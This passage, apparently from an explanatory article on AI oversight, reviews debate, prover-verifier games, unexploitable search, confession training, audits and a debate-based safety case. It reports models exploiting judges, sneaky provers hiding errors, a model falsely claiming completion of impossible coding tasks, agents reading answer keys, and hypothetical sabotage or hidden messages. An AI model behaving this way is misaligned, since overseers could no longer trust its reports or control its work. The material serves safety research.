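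Developers could instead track the policy's accuracy on a related task with known answers, such as mathematics, and stop training when it falls. This works only if the policy starts exploiting the judge on both tasks at about the same time, which nobody has tested.

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than constrained optimization to keep working as models improve, because debate uses the policy's own abilities to help the judge. They didn't run an experiment comparing the two. In their companion post, they hypothesize, consistent with this view, that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers add something to prevent this.

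### Answers that are easier to check

Another approach is to train the policy to write answers whose errors are easier to see. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with prover-verifier games on grade-school mathematics. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned it for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. As the models' training progressed, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

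The sneaky prover searches for errors that go unexposed, so the next verifier can learn from them. But the game needs known answers to decide which solutions are correct, so it can't run directly on tasks that lack them.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tried a simpler restriction that used no known answers or critic. They asked Alice to write solutions as numbered steps, each with a character limit, and penalized violations of the format. They hoped small steps would be easier for the judge to check, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They speculate that the format took capacity away from mathematical reasoning, but they didn't study the solutions in detail.

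A tidy format can also leave an assumption hidden. The wrong solution to the letter problem could easily be written in five short steps, one of which would still treat each subset of letters as having a single typing order.

Pairwise comparison was meant to keep the judge from being fooled by showing it a correct solution next to a wrong one, but it led Kenton and colleagues' policy to exploit the judge faster. The solution the judge chose earned 1 and the other earned 0, but the judge often chose for reasons unrelated to correctness.

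Comparing solutions directly can also magnify a judge's small bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge scores a persuasive wrong solution at 1.0 and a correct one at 0.9, but prefers the wrong one in 80% of direct comparisons. Using comparisons as the reward widens the gap in expected reward from 0.1 to 0.6. At λ = 5, training then multiplies the odds of the wrong solution by 20 instead of 1.6.

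The pairwise test was preliminary and had no separate set of validation problems. Neither technique was combined with a critic. Numbered steps might help a critic more than the judge, since a critic limited to 100 words could name the step that fails.

### Unexploitable search

Even a strict format leaves the policy many choices. A program can meet its specification in thousands of ways, and a judge who confirms that one version works may have no reason to prefer it to another. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses policies that use this freedom for their own purposes. For example, a policy advising on which experiments to run might always give sound advice but never mention something its developers have overlooked. Debating any single piece of its advice might reveal nothing false.

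The proposal describes a policy that earns close to the best achievable reward while also pursuing a secret goal, or hiding messages in its choices. Choosing at random among equally good answers would prevent both. Developers could reward random variation directly, but the policy might satisfy them by varying the names in its programs and keep the choices that matter fixed. The proposal therefore uses a game:

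1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag her output, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't flagged.

Suppose ten programs solve a task equally well. Bob's best strategy is to clear one at random and flag the other nine. If Alice always submits the same program, perhaps because it has a security hole she can use later, Bob can learn to flag it and win every time. If she picks at random, she wins one game in ten, which is the most she can guarantee.

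The proposal assumes that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar reward, such as the same program without the security hole. If so, at least half of the ten programs are good, and one chosen at random is bad at most half the time. To make training practical, Bob could define his classifiers with short prompts, so that they would ignore trivial differences such as variable names. This works only if short prompts can describe every dangerous property.

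A commenter on the post objected that Bob could also use classifiers that flag good outputs, in which case the game might push a well-behaved Alice into giving bad outputs half the time. Someone replied that harmful goals are hard to pursue together without losing visible reward, so the game would at least prevent Alice from serving the same goal across many questions. They conceded that ruling out every dangerous output, such as a backdoor in code, would need a much stronger assumption that probably doesn't hold.

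The post reports no experiments. One test suggested in the discussion is to train a model to write vulnerable code, then train it on the game and see whether its rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

The game is meant to stop a policy from coordinating small harms that the reward can't detect. It would do little about accidental errors that the debaters fail to expose, because it takes the visible reward as given. If wrong answers get a reward of 1.0 and correct ones get 0.9, choosing at random among the highest-scoring answers produces only wrong ones.

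The commenter preferred a KL penalty that pulls the policy toward human behavior. People would take over partly finished tasks and continue them as well and as safely as they could. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and the penalty would discourage the policy from departing from that model. The objections are that this could limit the policy once it surpasses people, and that it needs ongoing human work.

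Such a penalty could also make accidental errors more like human ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that reviewers may struggle to spot mistakes that no person would make. In their example, an AI agent names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

### Asking the policy to report its faults

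The policy may have information about faults that the critic and judge can't find. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to write a separate confession after completing a task. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the task. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model was GPT-5, trained on ordinary capability tasks. In a quarter of cases, it also had to report whether it had followed OpenAI's policy.

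In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is less reassuring if the model rarely misbehaved, because the unconfessed cases would then be a larger share of its violations. They would be about 9% of violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in one case in ten.

Keeping the confession separate from the answer matters even more in debate training. If the policy admits a weakness in its answer, the critic can quote the admission and the judge will probably lower the reward, so training discourages such admissions. A confession that neither the critic nor the judge sees avoids this problem, but it needs its own reward for honesty, which requires a person or model to judge whether the confession is honest.

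eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* describes a test of this weak point, in which a weaker model graded both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the policy learned to exploit the grader. A grader that can't see a flaw in an answer also has no direct way to tell that a confession left it out.

Confessions can reveal only flaws that the policy can recognize. If the model believed its mistaken assumption in the letter problem, it could honestly report no known errors. But it also invented comments from the judge in that solution, and it could report doing so without knowing the right answer. Such comments spread early in judge-only training, so honest reports of them could have warned the developers in time.

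Some errors fall between these cases because the policy overlooks them while writing but could find them on inspection. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with true labels suggests there are many, since Bob learned to classify another model's solutions reasonably well. But Bob needed the true answers to learn this, and DeepMind didn't test whether a policy can do the same for its own solutions after being optimized against a judge.

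Models sometimes conceal failures they should be able to recognize. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples. Honesty before training also doesn't guarantee honesty afterward. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that whether models disclose an objective failure at a task is unstable under reinforcement learning. Training runs with the same earlier history could end up with different reporting behavior. The main experiments didn't reward disclosure, and neither does a standard debate reward.

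### Audits with known answers

Developers can also test the policy with answers kept out of training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used such a check on models trained against their own judgments of grade-school mathematics, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, by the end it must have accepted at least 74 of every 80 wrong ones, so the exposure rate was at most 7.5%.

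No critic took part, so the result is not direct evidence about debate. But it shows how much a hidden check can reveal when the usual measure of success looks excellent. It also shows the risk of using other models as auditors, since judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were fooled by the errors, and a strict panel drawn from all three still accepted 55% of them.

The answers have to stay hidden from the policy as well as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early test runs in which agents could read the answer key because they had file tools and their workspaces still held the results of previous evaluations.

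### Planted errors

When no answer key exists, an auditor can insert known errors into answers that experts trust. If the auditor plants 200 errors and the judge rejects 180 of the altered answers after a debate, the estimated exposure rate is 90%. The test should also include unaltered answers, to measure how often the judge rejects correct ones.

The estimate applies to errors like the planted ones. In the earlier example where unexposed errors earn the same reward as correct answers, the debate exposes 75% of the starting model's errors. After training at λ = 5, it exposes only 8% of the policy's errors. An auditor who kept planting errors typical of the starting model would still measure 75% after training.

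Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument about AI systems that are trained for human approval and then do research. They report no experiment, but their argument is consistent with the results Wen and colleagues got with human evaluators.

Planted errors should therefore be as hard to find as possible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Prompting alone may not be enough, since Alice's first attempts to hide mistakes when instructed to were often clumsy. An auditor could train a separate model to hide errors from the same critic and judge, but that model might find different weaknesses than the policy did.

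Another test is to keep the policy fixed and train the critic further. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to detect debaters that deliberately avoid strategies that would earn more reward, but it could also reveal unexposed errors. If Alice's reward drops, the new critic has found either real flaws or better bluffs, and experts can read its critiques to see which. If her reward stays the same, there may still be errors that no critic of this kind can find or explain.

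### Sampling accepted answers

An auditor can avoid the mismatch between planted and real errors by examining the policy's own answers. Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge accepted and find no errors. If a share p of all accepted answers were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. With one error in the sample, the limit would be about 1.6%. Establishing a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error.

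This assumes the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor recognizes only a share s of them, the limit becomes 0.99% divided by s.

| Share of errors the auditor recognizes | Highest plausible share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 52%, as people did for trained programs in the study by Wen and colleagues | 1.9% |
| 45%, as Zhou's panel of models did for errors that fooled the original judge | 2.2% |
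| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | No limit |

Training could drive s toward zero for the errors that matter. If auditors think like the judge, training has already selected the sampled answers to get past reviewers like them. Auditors need an advantage over the judge, such as more time, the ability to run code, or access to evidence the judge never saw.

Measuring s on a few examples is risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a model judge that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched human labels on about 41% of the other 39.

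An auditor also has to sample rejected answers to estimate the exposure rate, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong doesn't determine it. Suppose the judge accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, of which 1% are wrong, and rejects 200, of which 150 are wrong. It exposes 150 of 158 errors, or 95%. After more training, it accepts 995 answers, again with 1% wrong, and rejects five, all of them wrong. It now exposes only five of about 15 errors, or a third, but an audit of accepted answers would give the same result as before.

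Each audit describes only the version of the policy that produced the sample. If training continues, the auditor needs new samples.

### A safety case that tolerates rare errors

No practical audit can show that a policy never makes an error that the debaters fail to expose. Buhl and colleagues ask whether a developer could still argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch relies partly on techniques nobody has developed yet.

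The system they consider is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an isolated datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacenter. The main danger is that it sabotages research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
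2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

In the fourth part, Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a hostile agent had chosen it to do the most damage, but suppose that successful sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, Z. If a run has 1,000 actions, Z is 5 and errors are independent, the chance of enough bad actions is 0.4% at an error rate of 0.1% and 97% at an error rate of 1%.

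A hostile agent's errors would not be independent. Over 100 such runs, an error rate of 0.1% means 100 bad actions, which could be one in each run or all 100 in the same run. Buhl and colleagues note that the runs must not be able to coordinate, which is one reason for resetting the datacenter. They also have a separately trained checker debate each finished paper several times, and they use the paper only if it is judged true every time. Like repeated critiques, this helps only with flaws that the debaters sometimes expose.

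Continued training addresses the risk that the agent behaves differently in deployment than it did in training. The developers evaluate every answer through debate and update the agent every k steps. If the reward were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system would grow in proportion to ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions and ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, so the average loss per decision would shrink toward zero as T grows. (This ρ is unrelated to the stability constant in prover-estimator debate.) An error rate of ε′ adds a term proportional to ρε′T to the total loss, and the contribution of this term to the average stays constant as T grows.

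If wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones, continued training optimizes further for wrong answers. The third part of the argument therefore depends on the second, which assumes that debate reliably rewards correct answers. Buhl and colleagues expect human judges' random mistakes to average out, but not their systematic ones, and consider good human judgment among the hardest requirements to meet. Their argument also needs evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward, and they acknowledge that there is no robust way to get it. They also note that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve outcomes when the reward function is bad.

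The sketch doesn't apply where a single error can be catastrophic. Buhl, commenting as Marie_DB, said the weakest part was the claim that only many errors could cause serious harm. Buhl's reason was that the agent might persuade people to change the set-up or interfere with its own continued training. The paper concludes that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases more broadly. It argues that established safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment research has often used them to justify a finished system. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes training and checks during deployment, but describes them as conditions of the argument and does not specify how developers would respond when one fails.

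Buhl and colleagues suggested that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, including Buhl, stressed how hard it is to know whether evidence is independent. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and are wrong whenever it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues concluded that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence.
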